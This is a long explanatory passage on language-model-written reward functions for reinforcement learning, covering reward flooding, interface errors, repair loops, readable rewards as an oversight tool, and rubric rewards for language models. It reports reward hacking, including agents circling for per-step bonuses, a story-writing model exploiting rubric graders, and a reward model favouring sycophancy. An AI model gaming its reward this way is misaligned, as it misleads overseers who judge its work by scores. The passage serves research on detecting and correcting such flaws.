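The main example is DoorKey-8×8, a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the square and 0 for failing. The language model's function adds bonuses to this reward. These bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most, because they don't have to take the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved preserves the optimal behaviour.

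### Reward flooding

Flooding happens when small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

Anyone can check this function with arithmetic before training. The step limit is 640, and *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) shows a direct route that takes 18 steps. The tightest possible circle alternates forward steps with turns, so half its steps are forward. If the same is true of the direct route, the returns without discounting are:

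| Behaviour | Forward bonus | Finishing reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 18 steps | 0.18 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| Circle for 640 steps | 6.40 | 0 | 6.40 |
| Circle, then finish on the last step | 6.40 | 0.10 | 6.50 |

Circling earns more than five times as much reward as finishing promptly. Even an agent that knows the way to the goal earns the most by delaying, because it loses only 0.9/640, or about 0.0014, for each step of delay, while circling earns an average of 0.01 per step.

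Discounting makes the comparison much closer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tight circle is worth 1.00 and the direct route 0.99. A wider circle has fewer turns and is worth more, about 1.33 if two thirds of its steps are forward. An untrained agent also doesn't know the direct route. It collects the forward bonus from its first episode onward but rarely reaches the goal.

The agent that paced back and forth in the corridor exploited the same flaw. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an older case, in which an agent in a boat race kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race.

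A bonus unrelated to the task can also lower an agent's success rate if its weight is too high. Wang and colleagues tried Random Network Distillation, a method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. On DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded every time when this bonus had a weight of 0.01, about 15% of the time at 0.1, and under 5% at 0.5. On the larger DoorKey-8×8, adding the bonus to the generated rewards lowered the success rate from 58.3% to 0.1%.

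### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

Some functions failed because the model misunderstood the actions and variables that the environment makes available to the code. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. If a model mistakes these numbers for compass directions, it may write a function that is meant to reward moving left but rewards turning on the spot.

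Other functions looked up information that the environment doesn't provide, which can fail without an error message. In Python, for example, `info.get("door_open", False)` returns `False` if there is no field called `door_open`, so the agent never receives a bonus that depends on it. Official documentation can also mislead a model. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page lists the door-opening action as unused, although the agent needs it to get through the locked door.

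A fuller prompt prevented the errors that a program can detect. When Wang and colleagues described the whole interface, every function they evaluated passed an automatic check for invalid action numbers and unknown fields. Similarly, a list of variables was one of two changes that made the generated rewards work for Field and colleagues' robot hand. But this kind of check can't detect a valid field used for the wrong purpose.

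The remaining failure is a bonus too small to guide the learner. Wang and colleagues rarely saw it and found it hard to distinguish from a task the algorithm can't learn. Most failures in MiniGrid came from misreading the interface, and most in continuous control came from flooding. The researchers classified the failures themselves, and nobody else checked their labels.

### Trial run, diagnosis and rewrite

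The repair procedure for MiniGrid works like this:

1. The language model writes a reward function.
2. PPO trains a policy on it for 500 episodes, as a trial run.
3. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the function is good enough. Otherwise, a program compares the average reward per episode with the success rate and looks for known problems.
4. The model receives its code, the two averages, any warnings from the program, and a fixed list of common mistakes. It then rewrites the function.
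5. After at most three rewrites, PPO trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

The program has three rules. It reports reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. It reports weak shaping if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. It reports a plateau if the success rate is stuck between 10% and 70%, but only after more than 1,000 episodes, so this warning can't appear in a 500-episode trial run.

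In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the model's first function amounted to this:

```python
total = reward                        # the task's own reward
if just_picked_up_key:
    total += 0.2                      # once
if just_opened_door:
    total += 0.25                     # once
if holding_key and not door_opened:
    total += 0.01                     # on every step
if step_count > 0.8 * max_steps:
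    total -= 0.02                     # on every step
```

The prompt specified one-time bonuses, but the reward function the model wrote also rewarded the agent for holding the key. An agent that picks up the key on step 5 and never opens the door earns 0.2 for picking it up, 6.36 for holding it and −2.56 in late penalties, for a total of 4.00. An agent that opens the door and finishes in 18 steps earns about 1.5.

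The policy succeeded 29% of the time in the trial run. The language model removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, and the success rate rose to 67%. After another rewrite, the rate was 78%, and the policy trained on the final reward function reached 99%.

The program's rules could not have produced a warning at 29%, 67% or 78%, so the model must have worked from its code, the averages and the fixed list, which includes an instruction not to add bonuses on every step. The final function records the agent's progress through each room but gives no reward for it, although Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to tracking that progress. The function gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and subtracts 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed in one place for more than 60 steps.

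The rules can also give the wrong warning. Suppose an agent trained on this final function always opens the door but reaches the goal only 10% of the time. Its average reward is slightly above 0.5 despite the low success rate, so the program reports reward hacking, although the agent has learned most of the task. If a misspelled field prevents the agent from ever receiving a bonus, the problem would look like weak shaping, and the model might increase the bonus without fixing the misspelling.

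### Where repair helped

These are the average success rates over ten runs, each with its own generated reward. "Task reward" means that the agent trained without bonuses.

| Task | Task reward | One generated reward | After repair | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
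| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

The clearest gains are on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where picking up a key and opening a door are natural milestones to reward. A single generated reward averaged 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so most runs probably either solved the task or failed almost completely. A person could still write a reward that worked every time.

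On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without generated bonuses. FourRooms has no keys or doors to serve as milestones, and even the hand-written bonuses made the agent worse there. No approach worked on the last two tasks.

The KeyCorridor result is less reliable than it looks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with its default settings for several later tests, the averages over three to five runs ranged from 35% to 71%.

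### What the repair adds

The repair procedure uses more training and more calls to the language model than writing a single reward, and its prompt contains more advice. Any of these differences could explain the gains.

Extra training time is easier to rule out than other explanations for the improvement. Agents trained without bonuses for the same total of 4,500 episodes succeeded 4.7% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, compared with 57.9% and 54.8% for agents trained with one generated reward.

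Wang and colleagues tested the advice by running two reduced versions of the procedure. In one, they gave the model only the success rate and average reward and asked it for a better function. In the other, they added the fixed list of common mistakes but still left out the program's warnings.

| Information for the rewrite | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
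| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement on both tasks came with the fixed list, and the remaining differences are within the uncertainty. On DoorKey-8×8, one run without warnings ended at 1%, while the other nine averaged about 97%, the same as the full procedure. The warnings might have prevented that failure, but one run is too few to tell. A paragraph of general advice, which is easy to add to a prompt, may therefore provide most of the benefit of the automatic diagnosis.

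Trying more rewards also works well. When the model wrote three functions independently and the system kept the one with the best trial run, the success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. This used as many episodes as the repair procedure, and none of the success rates differs reliably from those after repair.

Wang and colleagues also built a small search in the style of Eureka. The model wrote two functions, and the system chose the better one. The model then revised it twice using only the numbers. With the same four model calls and 4,500 episodes as repair, the search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for repair, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. Both differences were again smaller than the uncertainty.

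The strictest test gave the model the full interface description and the general advice from the start. Each policy trained on a repaired reward was then paired with one trained on the model's first attempt, using the same random seed. Any difference within a pair had to come from the rewriting. There were ten pairs for each combination of model and task:

| Model | Task | First attempt | After repair | Difference (points) |
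|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

After Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, none of the six effects remained significant. The closest to significance was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where repair helped in four pairs and made no difference in the other six. If repair did nothing, four differences would all point the same way one time in eight, a p-value of 0.125, which the correction raises to 0.75. Four differences are too few to reach significance even when they all agree, so this result is weak evidence either way.

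With the better prompt, Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey-8×8 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 58.3% in the main experiment. Stronger models did even better, so there was less to repair. Someone using a current model should probably start with a complete description of the interface and the list of common mistakes, then decide whether the first reward needs rewriting.

The tests of individual rules mostly reflect noise. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer false warnings. But removing the plateau rule, which could not have produced a warning in any of these runs, lowered success from 71% to 18%. With three runs per version, chance can produce a difference of 53 points, so it could also explain the 29-point rise.

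### Separating the reward from the luck of training

Rewriting a reward can help only if the reward is what makes the results differ. To find out, one can split the variance of the final score into two parts:

Var[J] = Var_f( E[J | f] ) + E_f( Var[J | f] )

J is the score of a trained policy, and f is the reward function it trained on. E[J | f] is the average score over many training runs on the same function. The left-hand part measures how much these averages differ between functions, and the right-hand part measures how much scores vary between runs on the same function, averaged over all functions.

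Two hypothetical cases show why it matters whether scores vary between functions or between runs of the same function. In the first, half of the functions always produce a score of 1 and the other half always produce 0. In the second, every function produces 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. Both cases have an average score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. In the first case, all the variance is between functions, so replacing a bad function with a good one solves the problem. In the second, every function is equally unreliable, so replacing one with another doesn't help, and it makes more sense to train longer, run more seeds or improve the learning algorithm.

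The eight Meta-World rewards whose policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time can't be analysed in this way, because each trained only one policy. Wang and colleagues took five generated functions for each of four tasks and trained a policy on each function with each of five random seeds. The shares below come from those 25 runs per task:

| Task | Variance between functions (95% interval) | Variance within functions |
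|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66 to 100%) | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0 to 90%) | 50% |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 19% (0 to 70%) | 81% |
| Hopper | 7% (0 to 63%) | 93% |

The pattern fits the repair results, though only the DoorKey share is reasonably certain. Repair worked well on DoorKey-8×8, inconsistently on KeyCorridor and not at all on the Hopper.

A high share between functions makes rewriting worthwhile only if the model can find one of the better functions. A low share doesn't prove that the reward is fine. If all five functions omit the same necessary component, they will all do about equally badly, and the split will make training look like the cause.

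### Robots that run and hop

The repair procedure helped little on MuJoCo. On Reacher, where the arm has to touch a target, a single generated reward raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, and repair did slightly worse, at 73.7%. On FetchReach, a harder reaching task, repair raised success from 6.5% to 12.8%.

The automatic diagnosis did harm in the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. The average reward was around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5, so the program reported reward hacking after every trial run. In response, the model removed components that had been helping.

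Wang and colleagues replaced the rules for these tasks with two that compare the halves of a trial run. One reports a declining return if the average in the later half is below 90% of the earlier average, and the other reports stagnation if the two differ by less than 5%. The false warnings stopped, but the policies were no better than those from a single generated reward:

| Task | Task reward | One generated reward | Repair, original rules | Repair, new rules |
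|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, return | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
| Hopper, return | 453 | 485 | 525 | 472 |

The Hopper mainly needed more training. With 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 and no generated reward, it reached 882. MuJoCo's own rewards for these tasks already guide the agent at every step, so a language model has less to add.

### Telling the failures apart

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises recording task results separately from the training reward. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to walk in circles appears to be improving. The value of each reward component and a few videos provide most of the remaining evidence.

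| Sign | Likely problem | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while success stays low, and most of the reward comes from a component that pays on every step | Flooding | Multiply the payment by the length of an episode and compare the total with the reward for finishing |
| A component stays at zero, or pays at the wrong moment, in a recording where the rewarded event clearly happens | Misread interface | Carry out the event by hand and print the variables that the code reads |
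| Components pay at the right moments, but the amounts are tiny and the agent hardly improves | Weak shaping | Increase the bonus and repeat the trial run with the same seeds |
| The same function works with some random seeds and fails with others, or the score is still rising when training ends | Policy training | Train for longer and with more seeds before changing the reward |

A reward component can also stay at zero because the agent has never reached the event it rewards, so the check uses a recording in which the event happens. If every component works and the success rate is high but the person who requested the behaviour is unhappy, the code may have left out part of the request, or the movement may look unnatural.

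Several causes can produce the same training curve, so a diagnosis needs to be tested. *FARL* (2026), an automated system for designing reinforcement-learning setups, requires a prediction for each proposed change. For example, if a robot handles an object badly because of its reward, a new reward should make it hold the object for longer. If its observations make the target hard to learn, new observations should make it move more towards the target. The system then makes one change, keeps the rest of the setup fixed, and checks for the predicted improvement. If the result is unclear, it can train for longer, try another seed or run a different test.

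## What readable reward code lets a human overseer check

The agent that learned to walk in circles on DoorKey-8×8 had a reward whose flaw anyone could have found by multiplying two numbers. This is the basic argument for reward code as a tool of oversight: a person can see what an agent will earn reward for, and correct it, before training starts. Here is a made-up reward for a robot that scratches a patient's itch:

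```python
def reward(s):
    reach  = exp(-5 * distance(s.tool, s.itch))
    stroke = 0.5 * s.tool_speed * s.touching
    smooth = -0.01 * norm(s.action)
    return reach + stroke + smooth
```

The variable `touching` is 1 when the tool touches the skin and 0 otherwise. The agent earns reward for bringing the tool to the itch and for moving it while it touches the patient, and loses a little for large actions. No term depends on how hard the tool presses, so pressing with 3 newtons earns the same as pressing with 3,000, a force that one scratching policy in BIRD's study exceeded. An overseer who notices this can write one more term and add it to the sum:

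```python
    press = -0.1 * max(0, s.contact_force - 5)
```

The reward stays the same for forces up to 5 newtons and falls by about 300 at 3,000 newtons. The overseer can also write a test:

```python
def test_hard_pressing_costs_reward():
    gentle = scratching_state(contact_force=3)
    hard   = scratching_state(contact_force=3000)
    assert reward(gentle) > reward(hard)
```

The first version of the reward fails this test, and the second passes. If a language model later rewrites the function and leaves out the force term, as GPT-4 once dropped a penalty for a low torso, the reward will fail the test again and the overseer will find out before training.

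A neural reward model allows some of the same operations, but less directly:

| What the overseer wants to do | With reward code | With a neural reward model |
|---|---|---|
| See which variables count | Read the terms | Estimate the influence of each input |
| Find a missing or wrongly signed term | Compare the terms with a list of what matters, and check each sign | Search for behaviour that scores too high or too low |
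| Change one term | Edit a line and leave the rest alone | Collect new comparisons and retrain, which may shift other scores |
| Compare two versions | Display the lines that differ | Compare their scores on the same recordings |
| Test it | Run it on chosen states and trace a failure to a line | Run it on chosen inputs, with no line to trace a failure to |
| Keep a record of requests | Store each comment next to the lines it led to | Store the comparisons, none of which corresponds to a particular weight |

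The two kinds of reward differ least in testing, because a program can run either one on recordings, and measures such as the alignment coefficient and EPIC work for both. They differ most in the first row, because the saliency methods that Michaud and colleagues tried on neural rewards often highlighted irrelevant changes.

Reading reward code can help an overseer catch sign errors that watching the agent might not reveal. One reward function from the ICPL search penalised gentle movement. Anyone with the code could have calculated the penalty for zero movement and for a large movement, and seen that the large movement received the smaller penalty.

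Generated rewards are often short enough to read in full, like those for Field and colleagues' robot hand. When a system such as GRACE builds a library of shared functions, the reader also has to follow the calls between them.

### Arithmetic that the designers could have done

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and proposes eight checks for reward functions. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total.

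Another check finds out how much risk a reward accepts. Let p be the probability of arriving safely at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

The driving reward discussed earlier gives a return G of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability of a safe drive, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. By the same calculation, the most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United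 States.

A very large crash penalty can also teach a car that still drives badly never to move, like the robot that stood still after a complaint about its speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training.

The experts who designed these rewards could read every term and so could have done these checks, but apparently nobody did, or nobody acted on the results. Outsiders had less information. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers. A useful record therefore has to include these settings along with the code, since the discount factor can determine whether an agent earns more by walking in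 circles than by finishing.

### What the code leaves out

The first version of the scratching reward has three sensible terms but none for force, and a reader who isn't thinking about force won't notice the omission. Leaving a quantity out of a reward is as much a choice as giving it a weight, because it makes the agent indifferent to that quantity.

The best way to catch missing terms is to list the outcomes that matter before reading the code. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. A reader can then check whether the code has a term for each item. The list can also reveal overlaps, such as separate terms for collisions and repair costs that both penalize the same crash.

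Sometimes the overseer can't add the missing term because the program doesn't have the variable that term needs. If a simulator doesn't calculate contact force, or a real robot has no sensor for it, editing the reward won't limit that force.

A request may also have several reasonable interpretations. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of "keep the object stable", which could refer to the object's orientation, the contact force, its visible motion or some combination. If the code penalises rotation, a reader can see which meaning the language model chose, but needs the original request, and perhaps the person who made it, to tell whether that meaning was the right one.

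### Reading a reward and predicting behaviour

Even if every term is present and correct, a reader may not know what the agent will do. The 2026 review distinguishes evidence that the code runs, evidence that it represents the intended task, and evidence that it leads to the right behaviour after training. The roboticists who rated ROSETTA's code judged only whether it matched the comment. The agent's behaviour is harder to predict because it depends on how rewards add up over an episode and on how the agent learns.

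In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people trained in reinforcement learning design rewards. They gave 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water grid from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry.

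To test whether a reward described the right task, Booth and colleagues calculated its best policy directly, so that poor training could not affect the result, and compared that policy's score with the best possible score. When the food and water were in nearby corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when the corners were opposite. The other 53% failed to describe the task, even though each was short enough to read in a few seconds.

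Most of these mistakes came from judging each state by itself, which 83% of participants did at some point. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

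The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, as a rough calculation without discounting shows. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on this participant's grid. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it can eat for about ten steps before it has to go back. A trip to the food then earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there, about 10 × 1 while eating and 9 × −1 on the way back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. This assumes that the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, which would lower the total. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty at most a tenth of the time, so it earns at least 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

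Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Adding up the rewards over an episode would have exposed the problem, just as it exposes flooding. An overseer therefore has to use the reward code to calculate the total reward for several complete episodes, including ones where the agent does little or repeats the same actions.

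### A reward that suits one learner

An overseer can work out the best policy for a reward by arithmetic, but an agent may not learn that policy. To see how much this depends on the learner, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the grid using Q-learning with two discount factors, then ranked the rewards by the agents' scores under each. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. They also ranked 107 participant-written rewards under each of four algorithms, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward that works best for one learner is therefore a poor guide to which works best for another.

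Trial and error makes this worse, because designers keep whichever reward suits the learner they are using. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In the experiment, participants tried about four rewards each, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

Booth and colleagues then trained three standard algorithms on every reward that participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. With an algorithm called DDQN, one person's discarded reward led to a total score of 138,092 over 5,000 episodes, while the final choice led to 1,031. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the low correlations, because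 the discarded reward had to do better with only one algorithm, which might not be the one the participant used.

Systems such as Eureka choose rewards by training policies with one algorithm and one group of settings, so their rewards probably overfit to that setup. An overseer's approval of a reward for one training setup may therefore not carry over to another.

### Can people foresee the result?

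In Muslimani and colleagues' study of the alignment coefficient, the 11 practitioners saw two rewards at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. With only this information, they picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Adding the alignment coefficient raised accuracy to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings as well raised it to 95%.

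The researchers chose rewards that were hard to judge, including some that ranked states by their immediate appeal, so people might do better on ordinary pairs. Three participants made no mistakes even without help. The others' improvement came from a test rather than from closer reading, because the coefficient is calculated by running the reward on recordings.

In a second study, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. They had a description and pseudocode for every component. They could also see which recording an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs, and how much return their current weights gave each recording. Six of them also saw the alignment coefficient. Policies trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other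 five.

These averages are very uncertain. The standard error for the group of five was 20 points, the same as if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Still, most of that group probably failed, even though they could read the whole reward and changed its weights 50 times on average.

Information about rewards can help people find faults in an agent they are watching. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward the agent expected from each kind of event, and others saw saliency maps, both or neither. Only eight participants pointed out a bug that made the agent overestimate certain dangers, and all eight had seen the reward bars. However, these displays explained single decisions by a trained agent, which is easier than predicting an agent's behaviour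 from its reward code before training.

None of these experiments asked people to predict behaviour from a program that a language model had written. Such programs have named components and comments, which could make them easier to understand than four bare numbers, but they also have more interacting terms. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found that researchers had no comprehensive way to measure how well people understand a reward.

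### Repairing a flaw at its source

Defenders of readable rewards can reply that an overseer doesn't have to foresee every failure. Once someone has seen an agent behave badly, the overseer can find the line of code that encouraged it and correct the goal directly by changing that line. With a neural reward model, the overseer can only add comparisons and hope that retraining removes the fault.

Readable rewards that researchers fitted to preferences, without a language model, provide good examples. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a tree of simple tests. Each fork checks whether one variable is above a threshold, and each leaf at the end of a branch has a fixed reward per step. An episode's return is

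G = Σₓ nₓ rₓ

where nₓ is the number of steps the agent spends in leaf x and rₓ is that leaf's reward. The method first uses people's comparisons to estimate how good each recording is overall. It spreads that value evenly over the recording's steps, adds the forks that best explain the differences, and then removes those that contribute little.

Agents trained using about 600 comparisons from a program that knew the original reward did almost as well on four tasks as agents trained on the original reward. Bewley and Lecue then collected comparisons from 62 people. Agents trained using these learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but not to cross a maze to food. In a driving task, the car sometimes reached its goal and sometimes kept driving straight ahead.

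The tree showed why the car behaved as it did. It correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow strip around the car's starting line and, inside the strip, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car had always started out facing right and had mostly succeeded when the goal was on that side, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight. The method had treated a common feature of those recordings as a cause of success. A person can see this in the tree and remove the forks responsible, or collect recordings with a better mix of starting positions.

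Bewley and Lecue also had one person compare behaviours while an agent was learning to land. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised falling too fast, and the landings became softer. The feedback fixed the reward, and a reader could see the change in the tree.

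An overseer can make a similar diagnosis from reward code, which also names its components and states their purposes. A tree like this can only compare single variables with thresholds, and its reward is constant within each leaf. But its thresholds come directly from people's judgments, whereas a language model may write a plausible term that nobody asked for.

Fixing the reward code still depends on someone noticing the bad behaviour. A success rate would not show that a robot was pressing too hard, and a video might not either. Repeated fixes are also a form of trial and error, so they carry the risk of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. Knox and colleagues consider changes to a reward appropriate in two situations: when watching the agent has changed the designer's view of which outcomes matter, and when the designer is tuning shaping terms that are separate from the true reward.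 They closely examined eight papers that used shaping, and none described such a separation.

Generated code could follow this rule by putting outcomes in one function and guidance in another. The overseer would check the first function carefully and keep it fixed while the language model revised the second. If the guidance were potential-based, it would not change which policy is best.

### Readable rewards for language models

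Developers also train language models with neural reward models, which are similarly hard to read. They can rarely write the reward as code instead, because no variable records how helpful an answer is. A common substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model judge applies to each answer. People can read the criteria, but the judge that interprets them is also a neural network.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI developed ARGO, a method that searches for a rubric that reproduces a neural reward model's choices (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). A language model writes rubrics, a judge uses each one to choose the better answer in each pair, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics that lead the judge to the reward model's choices. For a reward model trained on the preferences of typical users, accuracy on new pairs reached about 76%. The rubrics showed that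 this model scored answers higher for concrete results, even ones with small errors, and for a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. A rubric for a reward model that rated web pages ranked visual layout above working buttons.

Unlike reward code, which computes the reward itself, an ARGO rubric only describes a reward. The description is 76% accurate, so about a quarter of the reward model's choices don't follow it, and those choices could reflect some of the model's worst faults. Sodhi and colleagues measured only agreement and did not train a chat model on the rubrics. They say it is unclear how reliably editing a criterion would improve a trained model.

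In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such edits. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. The reward for an answer was a weighted sum of its scores on those 89 criteria. They had each of three open models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted the initial weights to the rankings.

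For one model, Gemma 3, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues could see this in the list of weights and turned the reward into a penalty. They then fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. To measure the effect, they asked the trained models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for a kind of text absent from the training data, though some difference remained. This is direct evidence that people can find a wrong sign in a readable reward and change a model's behaviour by correcting it.

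Other edits also had mostly the intended effects. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful, but it also made answers to dangerous requests more harmful. Changing the weights on political arguments shifted the models' political lean and had little effect on harmfulness.

In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference data about job recommendations. Models trained with neural rewards picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric could penalise unequal treatment but had no criterion for which gender should benefit, so its weights could not directly reward the stereotype.

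These models learned from a fixed set of answers, so they had little chance to find new ways of exploiting the reward. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would lead to reward hacking. They also warn that a model could drift in any behaviour the rubric omits.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that reinforcement learning did exploit rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for a human expert, giving written feedback and a score. Because expert feedback is scarce in practice, most answers were graded by a copy of the weaker model, which either was given a rubric based on the expert's feedback or was fine-tuned on that feedback.

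After training, Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement in the expert's score each method had achieved. They defined 100% as the improvement from having the expert grade every answer:

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with a rubric | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Weaker model fine-tuned on feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% |

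The rubrics needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgments than full expert grading, and fine-tuning needed 3 to 20 times fewer. But rubrics improved only the stories, and rewriting the rubrics after the first round of training brought little further gain. The story writer learned to score nearly full marks on later rubrics while the expert's score stopped rising. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the gap between rubrics and fine-tuning was large.

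The better grader was therefore the one whose standards people could not read as a list. Written feedback was still important for training it. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a grader on only the expert's scores, the story writer began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.
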